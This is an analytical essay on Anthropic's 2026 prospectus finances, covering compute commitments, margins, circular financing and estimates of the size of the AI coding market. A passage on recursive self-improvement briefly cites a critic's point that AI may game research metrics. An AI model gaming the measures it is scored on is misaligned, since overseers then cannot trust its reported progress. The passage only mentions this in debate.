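Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, so its gross margin was 85%, which matches the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. But Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on all compute and infrastructure in those six months, or 55% of revenue, and at most 27% of that spending went to serving customers.

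Gross margin is therefore a poor guide to how much revenue Anthropic keeps. It leaves out the cost of training new models, and Anthropic has to keep training them because its lead over cheaper models may last only about half a year. It also leaves out marketplace fees, which Anthropic counts as marketing. If the marketplaces took 15%, as in the earlier invented example, counting their fees would lower the margin to about 78%.

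Kahn gives another $9.7 billion for research computing, which can't be right because it exceeds the total computing bill. The figure is probably the whole research budget, including salaries.

Revenue per dollar of compute is a stricter measure because it includes training. Some of the quarterly figures below come from subtracting one published total from another.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per $1 of compute | Operating result | Adjusted margin |
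|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.69 | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion | About −12% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

The ratio tripled in two quarters, mostly because revenue grew faster than the capacity Anthropic had ordered in advance. It then fell because Anthropic ran out of capacity and rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice. Such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, according to the amended prospectus, as quoted by Rijo. Anthropic doesn't disclose the premium. If it was 50%, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion at the long-term price, and the ratio would have been $2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. On that assumption,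 the ratio fell more because of a compute shortage than because the business weakened.

### Adjusted profit, reported profit and cash

Anthropic's result for the first half of 2026 ranges from a huge loss to a modest gain, depending on the measure.

| Measure | First half of 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | −$80.7 billion | Everything, including changes in the value of notes |
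| Operating result | −$0.7 billion | Revenue minus the costs of running the business |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.62 billion | The same, without pay in shares and some other non-cash costs |
| Free cash flow | +$3.45 billion | Cash from operations minus spending on equipment |

About $72 billion of the net loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a $100 note converts into shares that have risen to $300, the company records a $200 loss without paying out any cash. The exchange leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, but the loss doesn't show whether selling AI is profitable. Mowshowitz adds that the notes have in effect already converted, so such losses shouldn't continue.

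Adjusted profit also overstates what sellers keep because it leaves out pay in shares, which is a real cost to the owners. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. Its operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Leaving out only those charges gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, which is a fairer estimate of what Anthropic kept.

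Free cash flow also looks better than it should for a company that rents, because payments on future leases don't reduce it until the leases begin. Tully was surprised that Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment in the half year. But at the end of June, Anthropic also had about $321.4 billion of future leases under contract, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

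### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they come from different drafts and count different contracts. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) gives the lowest total, taken from a Reuters report on a draft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds an estimate for future capacity to Anthropic's signed contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the newest total.

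| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Minimum infrastructure spending over ten years, from a draft | IT之家 |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125–150 billion of estimated payments for chips in 2028–31 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven service contracts and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases | Kahn |
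| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, November 2 | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, November 10 | EconoTimes |

The last figure is the best because Anthropic calculated the total itself and included leases that haven't started. Adding up the separate amounts in the October filing would count some contracts twice. Even $900.9 billion leaves out $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

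Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or comes with a right to terminate. The remaining $682 billion or so, 76% of the total, is firm. Tully's figures give a similar share, with 70% of the $630 billion non-cancellable.

Anthropic's strictest contracts are with the big cloud companies. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The SpaceX agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, are much looser because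 either side can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted to spend a further $13.8 billion, according to Sacra. That is about a fifth of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes its suppliers over the following twelve months. Most customers can cut their use with little or no notice. Anthropic offers discounts to those who commit to minimum spending over several years, but contracted revenue grew 28% in the third quarter, more slowly than sales.

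### If revenue falls 30% short

Suppose Anthropic plans for $120 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027, about what $70.7 billion of compute would bring in at the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending. Its other costs, excluding stock-based pay and donations, were about 27% of revenue in that quarter. At that share, they would be $32 billion. This example assumes that half of those costs would fall in proportion if sales fell, and that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its commitments.

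| | Plan | 30% short |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $120 billion | $84 billion |
| Compute commitments | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Costs that fall with sales | $16 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Other fixed costs | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Result | +$17.3 billion | −$13.9 billion |

Anthropic loses $36 billion of revenue but saves only $4.8 billion, so a healthy profit becomes a large loss. It would break even with revenue about 17% below the plan. The shortfall is plausible because Anthropic's run rate in October was already only slightly below $84 billion, so revenue would end up near that level if sales stopped growing.

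Leaving SpaceX might not reduce the $70.7 billion. Subtracting Cape Fear Advisors' figures for the other suppliers from the twelve-month total leaves about $20 billion, enough for roughly six months of SpaceX at its full price of $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic therefore probably counts SpaceX's charges only until the earliest dates on which it could leave, so staying longer would cost extra.

One bad year wouldn't threaten Anthropic. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale raised up to $81 billion more. But its commitments rise to an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $84 billion a year, Anthropic would lose about $210 billion by the end of 2030, almost all of its cash, investments and sale proceeds combined. Some conditional contracts would probably lapse before that happened.

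Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. This rule is sensible, but how well it protects the company depends on the forecasts. Anthropic has also admitted that it underestimated how much compute it would need, and a company with too little capacity loses customers to rivals.

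### OpenAI, tool makers and cloud companies

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so its margin on coding is unknown. It has more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to Sacra, and has tested advertising on its free and cheapest plans. Advertising gives OpenAI a source of income that Anthropic lacks, but OpenAI also has to serve many users who pay little or nothing. It has cut its prices aggressively to win developers, which may increase its sales but reduces what every seller can charge.

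Tool makers keep less of each dollar but take less risk. In the earlier example, a tool maker charged $100 and paid $70 to a model company. If its own staff cost $20, it makes $10. If sales fall by 30%, its model bill falls to $49 and it still makes $1. The main danger for tool makers is that their supplier also competes with them. Sacra says Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

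Open-weight models give tool makers another way to lower their model bills. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. If the tool maker in the example moved half its work to a model that cost a tenth as much, its model bill would fall from $70 to $38.50. Competition might force it to pass some of the saving on to customers, but the model company would lose those sales either way.

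Hyperscalers earn money in more ways than anyone else: they rent out computers, collect marketplace fees, sell their own coding tools and own shares in Anthropic. Renting out computers most directly repays the investment in chips. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. At that rate, the central estimate of $36.5 billion for current coding spending would bring the owners of the computers about $21 billion a year. That is 8% of the $257 billion that the four largest hyperscalers' 2026 spending requires, compared with 14% when counting everything customers pay.

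Steady rental income also depends on the customer. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion. SpaceX may lose that income at short notice.

### Morgan Stanley's returns

Morgan Stanley's estimates suggest that AI computing is very profitable. 李 reports the bank's figures for return on invested capital, which is yearly operating profit after tax divided by the money invested.

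| Business | Revenue per gigawatt | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Selling model access from its own computers | $30.4 billion | 46% |
| Renting out chips | $23 billion | 31% |
| Selling model access from rented computers | $40.5 billion | 25% |

For a company with its own computers, the bank expects $17.9 billion of after-tax profit per gigawatt. A 46% return then implies an investment of about $39 billion, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion. At the US federal tax rate of 21%, the company's yearly costs are $7.7 billion. A 31% return from renting out chips, on the same investment, implies the same yearly costs.

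The bank therefore seems to assume that a model company has no more costs than a company that rents out chips, which leaves out researchers, salespeople and everything else needed to make a model. If those costs took 27% of revenue, as Anthropic's costs other than compute do, the 46% return would fall to about 29%, no more than the return from renting out the chips.

The revenue assumption is easier to defend. A model company that pays $23 billion in rent and earns $40.5 billion gets $1.76 per dollar of compute, just above Anthropic's $1.72 in the third quarter. But this ratio reflects today's prices. If the price of model access halved and costs stayed the same, the 46% return would fall to 15%, or to about 7% after including the extra 27% of revenue for other costs. The 25% return for companies that rent is harder to interpret because they have little capital of their own to measure profit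 against.

### Whether AI will become like the airlines

Marcus uses a comparison with airlines to warn about such price falls. An airline has to pay for the plane and crew no matter how many people fly. An extra passenger costs little, so an airline with empty seats will accept a low fare rather than none. When rivals offer much the same flight, passengers get most of the benefit and the airlines keep very little.

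Anthropic's accounts show how this could happen in AI. Anthropic has a gross margin of 85%, so it could cut prices by up to 85% and still cover the cost of serving each request. But at the same volume of sales, a 15% cut would wipe out its third-quarter adjusted profit. A rival with spare computers could therefore have good reason to charge prices at which the whole industry would lose money.

The best reason to doubt that sellers will cut prices is that they have little unused computing capacity. Anthropic writes that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and a company that has sold all its capacity gains nothing by cutting prices. The shortage may not last. Morgan Stanley expects the four largest hyperscalers' computing capacity to grow from about 36 gigawatts in 2025 to 144 in 2028. A shortage also helps the owners of computers more than model companies,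 as the cost of Anthropic's short-term compute shows.

Switching costs offer less protection. According to Sacra, companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. Existing customers spend far more on Claude than they used to, but this is better evidence that they like the product than that they would struggle to leave. Long contracts would do more to keep them, but so far these cover only a small part of Anthropic's expected sales.

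Sellers can protect their gross margins if their cost per task falls as fast as their prices. Suppose a task costs $15 to serve and sells for $100. If both fall by 40%, the gross margin is still 85%, but the seller has $51 left per task instead of $85 to pay for training and other fixed costs. It must sell 67% more tasks to make up the difference. According to Nolan, greater use more than made up for Anthropic's price cuts in the third quarter.

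Customers now pay Anthropic enough to cover its computing costs and leave a profit, so Marcus's comparison doesn't describe the present. It is more convincing for the years after 2027, when much more capacity will be available and Anthropic's fixed payments will be far larger.

### Money that goes in a circle

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a model company, which spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and still owns the shares it bought, but no outside customer has paid anything. This arrangement, called circular financing, is legal and can be sensible, since a young company may need computers before it has customers. But investors are mistaken if they treat the $10 billion as proof of demand.

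Anthropic has several such arrangements:

- Google bought about $10.0 billion of shares under a March agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more.
- Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares and may provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity.
- Broadcom, which designs chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and offers financing for the rent. Forlini puts the possible amount at $42 billion.

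In 2025, customers' money didn't cover Anthropic's computing bill. The company earned $4.6 billion and spent about $7.3 billion on compute, so investors had to cover the rest. In the first nine months of 2026, it earned $33.2 billion, spent $18.8 billion on compute and took in $6.6 billion of cash from operations. Circular money therefore explains little of this year's computing sales to Anthropic, though Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also among Anthropic's customers.

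The risk is greater for future sales. Zinner writes that Google's extra financing depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose access to it in the same year it needed help with its bills. Some suppliers also need outside loans to build what they have promised, and Anthropic's commitment to pay helps them borrow. Some of its power and data center agreements run for 20 years, and its Broadcom equipment leases run for five. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, lenders and power companies with no stake in AI coding could also lose money.

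An analyst can allow for circular money by subtracting a supplier's new investment in a customer from its sales to that customer. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $17 billion a year. If Google also invested $10 billion in Anthropic in a given year, only about $7 billion of that year's payments would count as money from elsewhere.

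## Estimating how large coding revenue could become

The simplest estimate of the future market multiplies the number of professional developers by what employers spend on each:

yearly revenue = developers × monthly spending per developer × 12

If spending on AI coding tools averaged $500 a month for each of 30 million developers, it would total $180 billion a year, and at $2,000 a month it would total $720 billion. The earlier central estimate of current spending, $36.5 billion a year, is about $100 a month per developer, so spending would have to rise about fivefold to reach the first total and twentyfold to reach the second.

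### How many developers there are

JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground* puts the number of professional developers at 20.8 million in 2025. SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025) puts it at 36.5 million at the start of that year, partly because SlashData counts anyone involved in a software project in any capacity. Thirty million is near the middle of that range. At $500 a month per developer, annual revenue would be $125 billion using the JetBrains count and $219 billion using SlashData's.

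Revenue estimates often mistakenly include amateur developers, few of whom will spend $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, on coding tools. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) put the total including amateurs at 48.4 million by the third quarter of 2025, which would give $290 billion a year at that price.

### What employers could afford

A single worldwide figure for spending per developer hides very large differences in pay. The table divides 30 million developers among regions in roughly the proportions that SlashData reports for all developers. The pay figures are rounded medians from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) for full-stack developers, who work on both the parts of a program that users see and the parts they don't. The table uses US pay for North America, German pay for Western Europe and Indian pay for South Asia, and assumes $30,000 everywhere else.

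| Region | Developers | Yearly pay | Total pay | $500 a month as a share of pay | $2,000 a month as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 6 million | $138,000 | $828 billion | 4% | 17% |
| Western Europe | 6 million | $75,000 | $450 billion | 8% | 32% |
| South Asia | 5 million | $14,000 | $70 billion | 43% | 171% |
| Elsewhere | 13 million | $30,000 | $390 billion | 20% | 80% |
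| World | 30 million | $58,000 | $1,738 billion | 10% | 41% |

At $2,000 a month, an agent would cost 1.7 times an Indian developer's pay. If agents made each developer's work 25% more valuable, an employer could spend up to about $2,900 a month per developer in North America without losing money, but only about $290 in South Asia. The worldwide spending limit would be $435 billion a year. If value rose by only 8%, in line with releases, the limit would be $139 billion. Buyers would gain nothing at these limits, so actual revenue should be lower.

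The pay figures understate what employers can afford because they leave out payroll taxes and other employment costs. An Indian developer who works for foreign clients may also be worth far more to them than $14,000 a year. But these corrections are too small to make $2,000 a month plausible worldwide.

It is more realistic to vary both spending and adoption by region. All the inputs below are assumptions.

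| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Western Europe, 12 million | 70% use agents, at $300 a month | 80%, at $1,000 | 90%, at $2,000 |
| Everywhere else, 18 million | 40%, at $30 | 60%, at $100 | 80%, at $300 |
| Yearly revenue | $33 billion | $128 billion | $311 billion |

The low case is close to current spending. The central case is a large increase, but an 11% gain in value would cover the cost for the average developer who uses agents in the two richer regions. The high case would require a gain of about 23%, which is possible only if most of the extra code is valuable.

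The companies that own the computers receive only part of this money. If they received 58 cents of each dollar, as with Anthropic in the third quarter, the central case would bring them $74 billion a year, or 29% of the $257 billion that the four largest hyperscalers' 2026 spending requires. At $720 billion of coding revenue, they would receive $418 billion, which is more than that $257 billion but only about a quarter of the $1.76 trillion they would need after investing $1 trillion a year for five years.

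### What could raise the ceiling

Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year. Fried reports, from the company's prospectus, that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. That small share of total expenses can still be a large share of a software development budget, so coding revenue may have less room to grow than the figure seems to suggest. Suppose a company has expenses of $20 billion a year and 2,000 developers. Then 0.1% of its expenses would be $20 million, or $833 a month per developer. If all of that paid for coding, the company would already be near the central case. To spend 1% of its expenses on AI, it would have to find many uses outside software development.

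People who are not developers could also become customers. SlashData found that the number of people using visual tools to build programs with little or no code rose from 5 million in 2022 to nearly 9 million in 2025. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised a coding agent and spotted an invalid calculation that had passed its numerical tests. Experts in other fields can therefore direct agents, but they still have to check the results. If 100 million non-developers each paid $20 a month, they would add $24 billion a year, but no survey shows that close to that many would pay.

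Demand for software might also grow if it became cheaper. Fried quotes the analyst Ben Bajarin as saying that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. If customers replaced a tenth of that with software they built themselves, and 5% of the lost sales went to sellers of agents, as in the earlier screen-recorder example, those sellers would gain about $7.5 billion a year. New kinds of software would have to provide the rest of the growth, but the extra apps released to the public so far have attracted little additional use.

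Security work could bring steadier income, because companies have to check each new release for weaknesses and attackers can use agents too. Anthropic's accounts don't show what customers pay for this, but an extra $100 a month for each of the 12 million developers in the two richer regions would add about $14 billion a year. Sellers may not be able to charge a premium for long, because the best open-weight models are only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

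Other office work is a much bigger opportunity than coding because there are many more office workers than developers. Customers have quickly adopted Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for such work, but that doesn't show how much they pay for it, and Claude Enterprise users who don't code cost an average of under $75 a month. If employers paid $75 a month for each of 200 million office workers, they would spend $180 billion a year, the same as paying $500 a month for each of 30 million developers. An analyst should count this money separately from coding revenue, even though it helps pay for the same chips.

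The largest claims about the market depend on this wider work. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic would probably tell investors its market was worth over $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's yearly economic output. This figure describes the activity Anthropic hopes to serve, not what customers will pay it. Anthropic also had a reason to present a large figure, because it was about to sell shares.

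### What could lower the ceiling

Sellers earn more from a price cut only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary of a report by the research group Exponential View, puts the elasticity for tokens at 1.2 to 1.8, meaning that a 10% price cut leads to 12% to 18% more use. If the price falls to a fraction p of its old level and the elasticity is e, spending changes by this factor:

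change in spending = p^(1 − e)

After a 90% price cut, spending would be 1.6 times as high if the elasticity were 1.2, 6.3 times as high if it were 1.8, and 37% lower if it were 0.8.

The published range probably overstates how much usage responds to price, because people also used more tokens as models improved and agents replaced chat. In the newsletter's own example, which is less encouraging than the range, Google processed about 50 times as many tokens while prices fell 97%. If customers had paid for all those tokens, spending would have risen only about 50%. In Ramp's November data, prices fell 21% and total spending hardly changed.

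Slowing growth in the number of developers also limits coding revenue. By JetBrains' count, the number of professional developers grew by 6% in 2025. SlashData found that growth in the total number of developers, including amateurs, slowed from 21% to 10% in a year, and expected that growth might stop within another year or two. Most growth in coding revenue would therefore have to come from higher spending per developer, which is limited by how much work each person can specify and check.

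Agents that do more of the work themselves could avoid that limit, and sellers could then compete for part of the $1.7 trillion that employers pay developers. But Dylan Patel points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that adding a million software engineers would lower the cost of an engineer. If agents cut the market price of a developer's work by half, the amount sellers could compete for would also fall by half, unless employers wanted much more software.

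Open-weight models could reduce revenue even if demand keeps growing. If half of the work in the central case moved to models that cost a tenth as much, revenue would fall from $128 billion to $70 billion.

### If coding agents speed up AI research

Some people think coding matters mainly because it could speed up AI research. Faster research would produce better models, which companies could sell for every other kind of work. On this view, the investment could succeed even if coding revenue were too small to justify it.

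Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, supports this argument. Patel, a podcaster who is not related to Dylan Patel, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument has three steps:

1. AI has become very good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, as its recent results in mathematics show.
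2. Much AI research consists of such problems, because a company can measure whether a change makes training more efficient.
3. Better training methods improve models at many tasks, including ones that are hard to check.

Patel also cites figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's figure measures a cost, and Anthropic is assessing its own product. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is better evidence, but invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, notes that Anthropic had a reason to show acceleration before its share sale.

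Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that coding itself is a small market, saying that IT is 1% of the economy and well-defined coding is a small fraction of IT. The 1% figure looks too low, since Business Engineer puts the IT sector at 9.4% of US GDP, but Patel's argument only requires coding to be much smaller than the rest of the economy.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part of research is finding a measure that AI can't game. Patel answered that researchers already have a good measure, which is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. That measure covers only part of what makes a model useful, so Wu's objection is strongest for work such as judging a business plan, where people disagree about what a good result is.

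The process may also be unable to sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI progress would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. In a simplified case where each improvement leads to another a fifth as large, an initial gain of 10 units leads to 2 more, then 0.4, and so on, and the total never exceeds 12.5. If each improvement led to one at least as large, progress would continue without limit. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the estimate.

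Patel also hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave around a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress, put the chance above 50%. They disagreed mainly about how far AI could speed up research with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

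Erdil also put the chance at 10% to 20%, and the difference between those two figures could decide whether the investment is worthwhile. Suppose an investor pays $100 for shares that will be worth $400 if the explosion happens and $50 if it doesn't. The shares are worth $120 on average if the chance is 20%, but only $85 if it is 10%. A lender has less reason to take the risk, because a loan earns only the agreed interest even if the explosion happens.

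When AI companies use their own agents for research, that also doesn't help cover next year's bills, because no customer pays for it. Dylan Patel expects AI companies to use a growing share of their computing power for research and a shrinking share to serve customers. That could lead to more valuable products later, but until then it leaves less computing power to earn money.

### How long the gains could take

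Businesses have often needed decades to benefit from a major new technology. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson as saying that electricity took about 30 years to produce a big rise in productivity. Companies first had to retrain staff and reorganize their work, which took more effort without producing much more output, so measured productivity fell before it rose. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

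Such a delay would be expensive for owners of AI chips. In the earlier example, $600 billion of chips had to bring in $158 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. If the chips earned nothing in the first two years, they would have to bring in $292 billion a year for the remaining three. After a 30-year delay, the original chips would have been worthless for decades, though some buildings and power connections might still be useful.

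The J-curve describes productivity at the companies that use a technology, not sales at the companies that supply it. Customers already pay for tokens while they learn to use agents. Business Engineer estimates that worldwide revenue from generative AI was running at about $175 billion a year in mid-2026, after removing double counting, and says it is growing three times as fast as revenue in earlier computing booms. A 30-year wait for revenue is therefore unlikely. A more realistic danger is that buyers will cut their budgets after two or three years because they have not yet seen a return.

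### Revenue forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Most of the prominent forecasts come from people or companies that benefit when investors are optimistic about AI. *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (Reuters, 2026) gives Anthropic's own projection for 2028. *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026) explains that Wall Street valued the company on revenue further in the future than usual. *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) relays figures that Goldman shared with a prospective investor. *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a more exact number for 2030.

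| Forecast by | Revenue of | Amount | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | $100 billion run rate in 2027 | Runs the company |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | $190–200 billion in 2028 | Was preparing to sell shares |
| Goldman Sachs | Anthropic | $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029, about $685 billion in 2030 | A lead bank on the share sale |
| Dylan Patel | AI labs | Hundreds of billions in 2027 | Founded SemiAnalysis, which sells research on AI chips and data centers |
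| theCUBE Research | Companies that run AI data centers or build models | About $780 billion in 2030 | Its parent company covers technology firms and their events |

Goldman's 2026 forecast of $52 billion looks achievable. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months, so it needs $18.8 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that, and its October run rate was equivalent to about $20 billion a quarter. The later years are much harder to check. If revenue grew steadily between Goldman's figures for 2027 and 2029, it would be about $245 billion in 2028, about 25% above Anthropic's own projection from August.

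Forecasts from a year ago already look out of date. In November 2025, theCUBE expected Google and Anthropic to earn a combined $130 billion or so from AI in 2030. Goldman now expects more than five times that from Anthropic alone. TheCUBE also forecast nearly $4 trillion of cumulative capital spending and just under $2 trillion of cumulative revenue by 2030, with break-even around 2032. Spending has also risen faster than expected. Dylan Patel expects about $2 trillion of capital expenditure in 2027 alone, far more than even his optimistic forecast of the AI labs' revenue that year.

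Goldman's $685 billion can't be mainly a forecast of coding revenue. Spread over 30 million developers, it would be about $1,900 a month each, or 39% of their total pay, all going to Anthropic. If Claude Code still brought in 30% of Anthropic's revenue, it would earn about $205 billion, well above the central case of $128 billion for all coding agents combined. The other $480 billion would have to come from products and customers that bring in much less today.
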